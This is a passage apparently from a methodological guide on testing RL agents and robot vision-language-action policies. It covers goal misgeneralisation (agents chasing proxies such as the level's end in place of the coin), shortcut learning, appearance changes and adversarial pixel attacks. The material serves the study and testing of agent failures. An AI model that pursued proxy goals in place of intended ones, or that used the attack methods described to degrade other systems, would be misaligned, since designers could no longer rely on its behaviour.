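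In ordinary play, the agent's value estimates were close to the truth and about as likely to be too low as too high. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, and the more reward the agent lost, the larger the error tended to be. Episodes were shorter and errors larger in the unreachable states than in the off-policy ones. The value estimates therefore did not indicate that the agent was failing, but the features in its last layer did, because the edits that hurt performance most also produced the features furthest from those of its training frames.

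The 14 per cent in the last row is odd, since removing enemies ought to make the game easier. Each edit had only one benchmark agent, so a single poor training run could explain it. A benchmark agent shows that a certain amount of reward is attainable, but the true maximum may be much higher. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, many with random disturbances in how the game responds. In several cases, agents trained on the undisturbed game beat agents trained on the version used in the test. Most of these agents kept their values in a table and saw no pixels, so the effect may be smaller for image-based agents. A tester can allow for this effect by comparing the agent with the best player available, whatever that player trained on.

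Networks trained on pixels can generalise better than the main Amidar agent did. That agent trained on a game that always starts the same way, so it had little need to learn more than one good route. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, the agent scored nearly twice as much from human starts and under all the edits, and it beat the main agent in every condition. With one enemy moved, it came close to the benchmark agent. Smaller fully connected layers also helped. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced performance in the edited games. Because results on edited states depend heavily on how varied an agent's training was, a tester should report the training variety along with the results.

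### Making the game easier

Many robustness tests make the task harder, so a lower score is difficult to interpret because people would do worse too. If an edit makes the task easier or leaves it equally hard, added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea to Atari games. It introduces HackAtari, which changes values in the console's memory while the original game runs. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of them simplify the game by altering or removing one part. The edits add almost no computing time, so researchers can also train agents on the variations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested image-based agents on up to 11 games and found that their scores fell sharply in simpler or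 slightly changed versions.

In Pong, the clearest case, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the paddle and largely ignoring the ball. One HackAtari variation changes the opponent's movement rule so that it stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Another changes the rendering to hide the opponent. The ball and the agent's paddle behave as before in both variations, so the agent needs no new skill.

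Blüml and colleagues used these variations to compare PPO agents that received different kinds of input. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In River Raid, the player flies along a winding river. The last column gives the share of its ordinary River Raid score that each agent kept on a variation called Linear River.

| What the agent receives | Pong | Opponent pauses | Opponent hidden | River Raid, share kept |
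|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale frames | 21 | −4.38 | no result | 85% |
| Frames with the background removed | 21 | 20.00 | 21 | 37% |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.25 | 21 | 33% |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.25 | 21 | 35% |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.44 | 21 | 37% |
| A list of object positions and properties | 21 | −21.00 | −20.88 | no result |

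All six agents play ordinary Pong perfectly, so the usual score doesn't distinguish them. When the opponent pauses, the agent that receives whole frames loses on average, and the one that receives a list of objects loses every point. Giving an agent objects instead of pixels therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts, and a list may make the opponent's position even easier to use. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masked images help because a convolutional network, which processes small patches, tends to respond to the ball next to the paddle.

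In River Raid, the agent with whole frames did better than the masked agents. The masks remove the river, so the masked agents probably learned its usual course from other clues, while the agent with whole frames could see the banks. A tester who had tried only Pong would have concluded that masking makes agents robust. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, changing how the cars move also hurt the masked agents badly.

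Blüml and colleagues defend the variations as fair because the network can learn what they demand. They cite earlier HackAtari experiments, in which agents trained directly on a variation did as well as agents trained and tested on the ordinary game.

### Is human performance a fair standard?

Whether a variation is easier is a matter of judgement, and testing it on human players is a good check. If people who have practised the ordinary game keep their scores on the edited one, the screen still shows enough to play and the task is still possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* likewise treats a variation as a simplification if people should at least keep their scores on it.

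When checking this with real players, half should start with the modified game, because if everyone plays it second, practice may hide a real drop in performance. The players should also be good at the ordinary game. Someone who loses nearly every point in ordinary Pong can hardly do worse in a variation, whereas an agent that wins 21–0 can only get worse. These precautions matter less for simple changes, such as a paused opponent, where there is little reason to expect anyone to do worse.

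A deeper problem is that people bring knowledge from outside the game. They know that balls bounce and that a coloured-in line is probably finished, while an Atari agent has seen only Atari frames, perhaps from one fixed starting position. Human success shows that the test is reasonable for the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent could have learned the answer from its training. A benchmark agent's success doesn't show this either, because that agent trained on the edited game. The agent with 50 random starting actions is better evidence, because it never trained on the edits and still did much better.

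An edit that people find difficult can still be a fair test, for example a ball that moves slightly too fast for human reflexes.

### Robots that reach for a missing object

Robot policies fail in similar ways. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The models below learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their failures don't show what reward-based training would produce.

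Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks whose test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. In one task, the model is told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm still moved to the usual spot and closed its gripper there.

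With the dressing bottle gone, the task is impossible and the arm should stop or report the problem, but it grasps at air instead. The demonstrations presumably never showed an arm stopping because something was missing, so this test alone can't show that the model is unable to find objects. The missing bottle is also an illustrated example, with no count of how often the arm grasps at air.

Moving the object gives better evidence, because the task is still possible. Models that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard tasks nearly always failed when objects were in new places. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed when the object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 tolerated moves of up to about 0.4 units. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements and do not really perceive the scene.

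In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always went to the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. But in two of the five tasks, the swap had put the object where a different task's object stood in training, so the arm could have been repeating a movement learned for that other task. Without those cases, the count was 29. Even when an edited scene is new as a whole, an agent can pass by repeating a learned movement, so testers should check new positions against every place the agent learned to visit.

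The swap couldn't show why the arm returned to the old place, since both the scene and the instruction were associated with that place in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the place used in the scene's original task, which suggests that they were relying on the scene. The three π models mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else, so they were relying on the instruction.

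They then examined how the instruction reaches the part of π0.5 that produces actions. That part can use the instruction directly or through image features that the instruction has already influenced. Blocking the direct route raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64, while blocking the instruction's influence on the image features reduced it to zero. The model had therefore located the moved object to some extent, but a learned association between the instruction and the old place usually overrode this information. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route still left 199 correct reaches out of 200, so tests on those scenes would not have exposed the conflict.

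They also scored reaching the right object separately from completing the task. On one group of tasks with moved objects, the model SmolVLA reached the right object in 88.8 per cent of attempts but completed none of the tasks. Success rate alone would not distinguish it from a model that never reached the object.

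## Choosing inputs that separate the intended goal from its usual signs

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where an agent could earn full reward by heading for the coin, heading for the wall beside it, or moving right. To find out which of these an agent learned, a tester needs levels where the three lead to different actions.

### Finding inputs on which the goals disagree

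The tester starts by listing everything that regularly accompanied the reward in training. If the latent state is available, recorded play can supply the list. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined how closely the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are related in Pong by recording both every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. Looking inside the agent is a poor substitute for such a list. The same paper includes importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, for a DQN agent. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play, but the agent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

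The tester then treats each item on the list as a possible goal and looks for levels where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact condition. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a proxy, meaning a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A level θ is non-distinguishing if

argmax over π of V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax over π of V^R(π; θ),

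where V is the expected return under each goal. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so perfect pursuit of the proxy costs the agent nothing. If some policy is best for the proxy but not for the intended goal, the level is distinguishing.

Moving the coin is therefore not always enough. If it lies on the only route to the right end, an agent that just runs right will still collect it. If there are two equally short routes and the coin lies on one, the level can distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the right end, but an agent that ignores coins may still pick it up by luck.

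If an agent was trained in mazes where the only object was a yellow line, a tester could combine two colours with two shapes to make four objects, then offer the agent each of the six possible pairs.

| Objects in the maze | If it seeks anything yellow | If it seeks any line | If it seeks only yellow lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line, red gem | yellow line | yellow line | yellow line |
| yellow line, yellow gem | either | yellow line | yellow line |
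| yellow line, red line | yellow line | either | yellow line |
| yellow gem, red line | yellow gem | red line | no preference |
| yellow gem, red gem | yellow gem | no preference | no preference |
| red line, red gem | no preference | red line | no preference |

The pair in the top row can't distinguish the three goals, because all three lead to the same choice. The yellow gem and the red line are the best single test, because only this pair sends a colour-seeker and a line-seeker to different objects. But this test can't distinguish every possible goal. An agent might value yellow and line shape separately and add the two values. It would choose the yellow line whenever one was present, just like an agent that seeks only yellow lines, but it would also choose a yellow gem over a red gem.

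An agent's choice between two objects is evidence of a preference only if the agent can see both and reach either. The tester should first show each object alone, and then run every maze twice with the objects swapped. Without the swap, an agent that takes whichever object is nearer can appear to prefer a colour.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on modified versions of three games, each with a different coincidence in training.

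| Environment | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the far right | coin in a random reachable place | generally ignored it and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | yellow line in a random place | yellow gem and red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
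| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which are a display of the keys it already holds.

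When Langosco and colleagues instead changed the contrast of the CoinRun frames, the agent only lost its competence. Testers can't infer an agent's goal if it can no longer play, so an input meant to distinguish between goals should leave the agent's skills intact, and testers should check that it did.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level and the coin made no discernible difference, which suggests that the critic assigned high value to the end wall.

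To see whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, they made the wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases, the agent went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A tester relying on the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent's proxy goal was to reach the wall.

More varied training reduced the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end hit it more often than that, so they had not ignored it entirely. The failure was harder to reduce with the cheese. The agent kept relying on location until the researchers varied the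 cheese's position across quite a large region around the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. At α = 0.02, ignoring the coin lowers the average return by at most 0.02.

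In experiments on three games, agents given ordinary training needed some levels that separated the intended goal from its usual signs in order to learn that goal. These levels had to make up about 10 per cent of training levels in two games and 1 per cent in the third. Training that favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return usually worked with smaller shares. These agents saw grids of zeros and ones rather than pixels, so the percentages may not apply to camera images.

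They also tested each agent on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Some agents reached the cheese in part of the maze but missed it elsewhere. These agents could have passed or failed a test with only one new cheese position, depending on which position was used.

### One agent is a sample of one

The 89 per cent result looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes.

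They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each frame from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the gem about a fifth of the time and the red line about half the time, so the agent often could not have chosen the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a smaller maze with no dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps and a random agent in about 96, so the number of steps measured competence separately from preference. An agent on its way to a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so choosing an object 80 per cent of the time counts as a full preference for it.

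They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

This happens because the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and training favours neither. On a black background, a green line is missing from the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid sees only the gem, while one that relies on the green grid sees both objects and may choose between them by shape.

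The red line probably gave a more uniform result because the maze's background textures are spread unevenly over the three grids. With black backgrounds and 100 new agents, red and green lines gave similar results. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly.

This explanation is incomplete. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks exactly like a red one in that grid, yet these agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this.

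They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Such variation is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that small changes in initialisation or data order can produce policies that perform very differently.

Testing one agent therefore provides evidence about that agent but little evidence about others trained in the same way. If one seed in ten produces a certain preference, a tester needs 29 agents, each trained from a different seed, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. If one seed in 512 produces it, the tester needs about 1,530. Someone who plans to use only one network can focus on testing that network, but should repeat the tests after retraining it, even if only the seed has changed.

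Preferences do have some structure. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents on one goal object, or on two in turn, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C also 73 per cent of the time, the model predicts that it will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. A tester may therefore learn a lot from testing only some of the possible pairs.

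In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result, so neither preference is a general rule. Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some attraction to features of the first, so the list of candidate goals should cover earlier stages of training as well as the last one. Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so their patterns across many agents are more reliable than any comparison between two agents.

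### The same test on robots

Robot policies trained by imitation also learn to rely on coincidences in their training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. The arm succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts and often performed the task it had seen from that camera position in training. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75 per cent and the arm stopped performing the wrong task.

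Variety alone doesn't help if tasks and viewpoints remain paired. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, reduced success on swapped combinations to zero. Xing and colleagues measure the pairing between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, with normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)), where I is the information the two factors share and H is the entropy of each. The value is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For example, if two sets of recordings have no tasks or viewpoints in common, the value is 1 when each set has one task and one viewpoint, but falls to 1/3 when each set has every combination of four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common. A tester with access to the training data can use this measure to decide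 which pairings to break first.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a robot pulled books from a shelf horizontally or vertically, and each direction usually appeared with one background colour. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for the failures and rebalanced the data, the success rate reached 84 per cent against the background usually paired with horizontal pulling.

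*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept familiar scenes and gave new instructions, as Zhang and colleagues did. With the model OpenVLA-OFT, the gripper touched the requested object 4.7 per cent of the time and the object from the scene's original task 83.6 per cent of the time. With π0.5, the rates were 30.8 and 65.6 per cent.

They also ran the ordinary tasks with no instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69 per cent of them. Removing the cue that is supposed to determine the right action is an easy way to check an existing test. If the score stays high without it, the test can't show that the agent uses that cue.

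### What counts as a wrong choice?

Training on yellow lines does not establish whether a yellow gem is better than a red line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call choosing the gem a goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. They add that when training leaves the goal open, such failures are unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal. In that case the training is at fault, as with the coffee-making robot and the vase. The test is still useful because it shows the designer which levels to add.

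How to interpret a failure depends on whether any training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. If the cheese was away from the corner in 1 per cent of an agent's training levels and the agent still goes to the corner, it had evidence against its proxy and failed to use it. The keys are a borderline case. Picking one up never earned a reward, so the agent could have learned that keys have no value of their own, but chests were plentiful, so it rarely lost anything by collecting every key. A report on such a test should therefore include the share of training levels that distinguished the goals.

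The practised players who check whether an edited game is fair can also help identify ambiguous inputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, people practised one of 15 Atari games and then played a variation of it. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, although everyone played the variation last. If people who have seen only the training levels disagree about what to do in a new one, the tester should report the agent's choice as a preference rather than as a pass or fail. If the designer wrote down the intended goal beforehand, the tester can also report whether the choice matched it.

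Once the designer adds distinguishing levels to the training set, those levels no longer test anything new. An agent trained with coins on ledges may have learned to search ledges, so the next test needs a ledge with no coin and a coin somewhere else.

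## Choosing inputs that change only the appearance

If a test changes only the artwork and keeps the latent state, rules and rewards the same, the best action in each state also stays the same, so the agent's ordinary score measures how well it can play. If a test instead moves a coin and the agent runs past it, testers can disagree about whether the agent made a mistake, because its training may have left the goal ambiguous.

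A change in appearance can spoil the test if it also gives the agent false information or alters the game itself. A filter that brightens a whole CoinRun frame also brightens the corner squares that encode the character's speed, so the frame shows a false speed. New artwork can alter the game if, for example, a larger picture of an enemy comes with a larger collision area. To check for this, the tester can replay the same recorded actions from the same seed with both sets of artwork and confirm that the game's latent states are identical at every step.

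### Why a new look acts like a new policy

Cherepanov and colleagues call an agent's policy over latent states, averaged over the images that a renderer might draw, its induced state policy. If ξ is one setting of the graphics and O_ξ is the renderer with that setting, then

π_ξ(a given s) = Σₒ π(a given o) O_ξ(o given s).

By their theorem, an agent that sees images drawn with setting ξ and follows π produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as an agent that sees the latent state directly and follows π_ξ. The two agents therefore have the same expected return, and the same average for anything else computed from states and actions, such as distance travelled or success rate.

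Suppose a level has three pits and the agent has one chance to jump each. With the training artwork it jumps with probability 0.95, so it clears the level with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. A new renderer draws each frame with a light or dark floor, with equal probability. The agent jumps with probability 0.95 when the floor is light, but only 0.35 when it is dark. Its induced policy therefore jumps with probability ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.65, and it clears the level with probability 0.65³ ≈ 0.27. A player who saw every pit perfectly but jumped each with probability 0.65 would clear the level equally often.

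If the game instead picks one floor colour for the whole level, each colour is a separate setting ξ. The agent then clears 86 per cent of light levels and 4 per cent of dark ones, or 45 per cent overall. Half the floors are dark in both tests, so a report should state both what the appearance changes to and how often it changes.

The proof assumes a memoryless policy, one that reacts only to the current image. If an agent takes four frames as input or has an internal memory, its actions also depend on earlier images, so a single set of action probabilities for each latent state can't describe its policy. Even then, artwork can affect the score only through the agent's actions. The theorem doesn't show whether new artwork will lower the score or why a network reacts to it.

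### What KAGE-Bench found

In the KAGE-Bench game, a character has 500 time steps to run and jump along uneven ground. It succeeds by travelling 490 units, which is close to the length of a perfect run. The agent receives a small reward for covering new ground and penalties for each jump, for standing still and for each time step.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on single frames and tested them on 34 pairs of training and test settings that differ in only one aspect of the graphics. They used ten seeds for each pair and 128 episodes in each evaluation.

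| What changes | Pairs | Success, training graphics | Success, test graphics | Fall in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| The character's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

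With filters, the agents still covered 88 per cent of their usual distance but hardly ever finished. An agent must complete nearly the whole course to succeed, so a few badly timed jumps can make an otherwise good run fail.

A constant policy that always jumps to the right succeeds 59 per cent of the time. In five of the six rows, the trained agents succeeded less often than this on the test graphics. But the constant policy's return is about −5,000, nearly all of it from 500 jumps at a penalty of 10 each. A policy that acts at random never succeeds, yet its return is higher, at −3,892. Trained agents mostly scored between −10 and −600 on their training graphics. If an agent reacted to strange graphics by always jumping right, it would still succeed 59 per cent of the time, and the failure would show only in its return.

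The results for new backgrounds depend heavily on the training backgrounds. Agents trained on plain black succeeded 90 per cent of the time on black, but 7 per cent of the time on purple and 1 per cent on random noise. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds fell only from 80 to 65 per cent on three new colours. With one picture as the training background, success fell from 94 to 85 per cent on a different picture, and with three pictures it did not fall (77 and 78 per cent). Agents trained on plain black can perhaps find the ground by looking for anything that isn't black, a rule that fails when the background has a colour.

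Shapes that resembled the character hurt performance more than varied clutter did. Adding figures drawn from 27 different designs to the scene had no effect on the success rate, but adding seven moving shapes that looked just like the character cut it from 75 to 6 per cent. The second test may be unfair, because an agent that sees one frame at a time can't find the right shape as a person could, by pressing a key and watching which one responds.

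Robustness to one change didn't reliably carry over to others. Covering random patches of the training frames with colour raised success among the seven lookalikes from 6 to 34 per cent, but lowered success on recoloured ground from 32 to 4 per cent.

The way the researchers chose their scores is a weakness. They evaluated each agent several times during training and kept the best value of each measure, to estimate the best transfer a method could achieve. The success rate and return in a row of results may therefore come from different points in training, as may the training and test scores, and it's possible that no single version of the agent achieved all of them. Choosing a point in training by its test score also requires test images that a user wouldn't have in advance.

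Taking the maximum also inflates scores by chance. The published settings imply about five evaluations per run. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 50 per cent, the best of five 128-episode evaluations would average about 55 per cent. This can't explain a fall from 0.83 to 0.11, since the test score is inflated too, but it makes small gaps unreliable. Someone testing a single agent should choose the version using only the training graphics, then report every measure for that version.

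### How strong should the change be?

Filters had the worst results partly because the researchers chose extreme settings. They rotated every hue by 180 degrees, removed all colour, and set contrast to 128 where 1 is normal, which pushes nearly every colour value to its minimum or maximum. Pixelation was more moderate, at factor 3 on a scale they illustrate up to 6, and it reduced success by only a third. The researchers picked the 34 pairs after trial runs with the same kind of agent, and warn against treating the order of the rows as universal.

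For a real camera, the tester can measure the range of brightness and colour from recordings made at different hours and in different seasons, and the sensor noise from repeated pictures of a motionless scene. If 98 per cent of recorded frames are between 0.7 and 1.5 times as bright as the training images, that range belongs in the written domain. A game agent that gets its frames straight from the renderer has no sensor, so its range should come from the graphics settings and artwork that players will use.

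The tester should then vary the strength of the change from zero to well beyond the expected range. If the score collapses at a brightness of 1.6, that is a warning even if the expected range ends at 1.5, because the recordings may not include an unusually bright day. Testing many strengths also shows whether the score declines gradually or drops suddenly, which a test at a single strength can't show.

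A brightness sweep eventually removes information the agent needs from the image. Suppose that, on a grey scale with a maximum of 255, the floor is 180 and the pit beside it is 120. Multiplying both by 1.4 gives 252 and 168, which makes the edge clearer than before. At 1.8 the floor is clipped to 255 and the pit reaches 216. At 2.125 both are 255 and the edge is gone. A tester who knows the latent state can calculate this limit by comparing the pixels on either side of the edge. From that point on, no agent can find the pit from that frame, so falling in no longer counts as an agent error, and the expected response changes from carrying on to acting cautiously.

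For most changes, the limit is harder to calculate, but people can help find it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) tested how well about 2,000 people could recognise cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and compression. The paper requires an image classifier to cope with any change that doesn't affect human performance.

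They measured the strength of a change by its effect on the picture, because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening can reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph. Their measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Based on their data for frost, they require a classifier to keep its accuracy up to a value of 0.84 and to keep giving the same labels up to 0.91.

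The same method can be used for an agent, but these numbers don't transfer directly. Recognising a car in a photograph is easier than judging when to jump, and the measure suits noise, blur and colour but not a moved camera. Practised players can play as the change is made stronger, until their scores drop, and a benchmark agent trained on the altered frames can serve as a second check. If neither can play, the change is probably too strong.

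### One factor at a time, or several together

Many benchmarks change several things at once. Cherepanov and colleagues point out that in Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, a gap between training and test scores reflects both new artwork and new arrangements of the scene. RL-ViGen covers walking, manipulation, navigation and driving, with changes to textures, lighting, viewpoint, layout and the robot's body. The Distracting Control Suite separates its visual distractions, but it has only a few kinds, and large sweeps in its simulator require a lot of compute.

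*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) used RL-ViGen's visual changes both separately and together. On six simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, it tested seven changes one at a time, each at two strengths: the colour of the body, the colour of the background, a video as background, the camera's position, and the light's position, colour and movement. On four robot-arm tasks, it used ready-made scenes that combine several changes.

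One of the agents, TD-MPC2, plans by predicting several steps ahead, so an error in reading the image can grow with each step. When each change was tested separately, its normalised score was about 0.32 under strong changes to the colour of the background or the light, and about 0.05 with a strong video background. Its typical score on the robot-arm tasks was close to zero, but those scenes combined changes, so it's unclear which one was responsible.

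The SimGRL agent scored highest against the strong video background, at about 0.79. Its training had included frames overlaid with other pictures, so the test resembled its training. Testers should therefore find out which alterations an agent was trained on and include different kinds in the test.

Park and colleagues also rotated the camera, by up to 27 degrees about each axis in the mild version and 72 in the strong one. Every method's performance dropped sharply. In some pole-balancing frames the pole and cart were entirely out of view, so failure there is not evidence of poor generalisation. A camera test needs a check that the important objects are still visible.

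Results for robots trained by imitation confirm that camera changes should be tested separately. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Libero-V, which separates four kinds of change on the LIBERO household tasks. Without adaptation, the model π0.5 succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attempts with new lighting, 96.0 per cent with new textures and 93.5 per cent with image noise, but only 48.5 per cent with a moved camera. The average of 83.6 per cent is not close to any of these results.

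Libero-V also groups its camera moves by size. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on many viewpoints succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time after small moves, 65.5 per cent after medium ones and 42.1 per cent after large ones.

Li and colleagues then gave π0.5 one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint and adjusted only about 4,000 parameters, which rescale and shift its image features. Success with the moved camera rose from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent. The part of the model that produces movements stayed the same, so most of the earlier failures came from how the model represented the image.

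Lighting changes hardly affected π0.5 but severely reduced the performance of the KAGE-Bench agents. The strength of the changes, the tasks and the training all differ, so a ranking of visual factors from one benchmark is a poor guide to another. Memorisation could also explain the high scores. An arm that repeats memorised movements, as LIBERO models often do, will pass a lighting test while making little use of its camera images, so the test needs to be paired with one in which an object has moved.

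Good scores under new lighting don't show that a model has kept the broad visual knowledge from its earlier training on pictures and text. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) asked the model OpenVLA to put a carrot on the board that showed a named symbol. OpenVLA was much worse at recognising traffic signs, arrows and weather icons than the vision-language model it was built from, and only its recognition of colour was intact.

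Tests that combine several changes are still useful, because real conditions change together. At dusk, a camera image becomes darker, bluer and noisier, and an agent that can handle each change alone may fail when they occur together. It makes sense to test the factors separately first, then add the combinations that the agent is likely to meet.

### Worst-case changes and everyday ones

An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to the pixels that lowers one particular agent's performance as much as possible. Ordinary changes, such as brightness or compression, don't depend on the agent. If J(π; c) is the agent's expected return under change c, an attack looks for the minimum of J over all changes within some size limit, while an ordinary test estimates the average of J over the changes expected in use. An agent that plays perfectly at 999 brightness settings and fails completely at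 one has a high average return despite its low worst-case return. An attack that finds no harmful change doesn't prove that the agent is safe, since a better search might find one.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared the two on Atari agents. The attack used the agent's own network to find the smallest change that would make the agent prefer a different action. The table gives the share of the agent's score lost under each change, where 100 per cent means the score fell to the lowest possible value.

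| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 98% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 58% |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 99% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| Rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% | 58% |

Ordinary changes did about as much damage as the attack, and in James Bond a one-pixel shift did nearly twice as much. Most of the ordinary changes also left the frame closer to the original than the attack did, according to a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity.

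However, the settings differ from game to game, so Korkmaz presumably looked for ones that did harm. The results show that harmful ordinary changes are easy to find, but not that a typical one is harmful. Some of the settings also change the image a lot. In River Raid, the change multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything darker than about 115 out of 255 black. If an object vanishes into the background as a result, missing it isn't the agent's fault.

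Adversarial training teaches an agent to withstand attacks by including small worst-case changes in its training objective. At the settings in the table, a change of brightness and contrast nearly wiped out the scores of both ordinary and adversarially trained agents, so the test couldn't separate them. A sweep of brightness did separate them, because adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value left ordinary agents almost unharmed but made adversarially trained ones collapse. Korkmaz suggests that attacks mostly add fine detail, so training against them protects the agent from changes in fine detail and can leave it more exposed to broad changes such as brightness.

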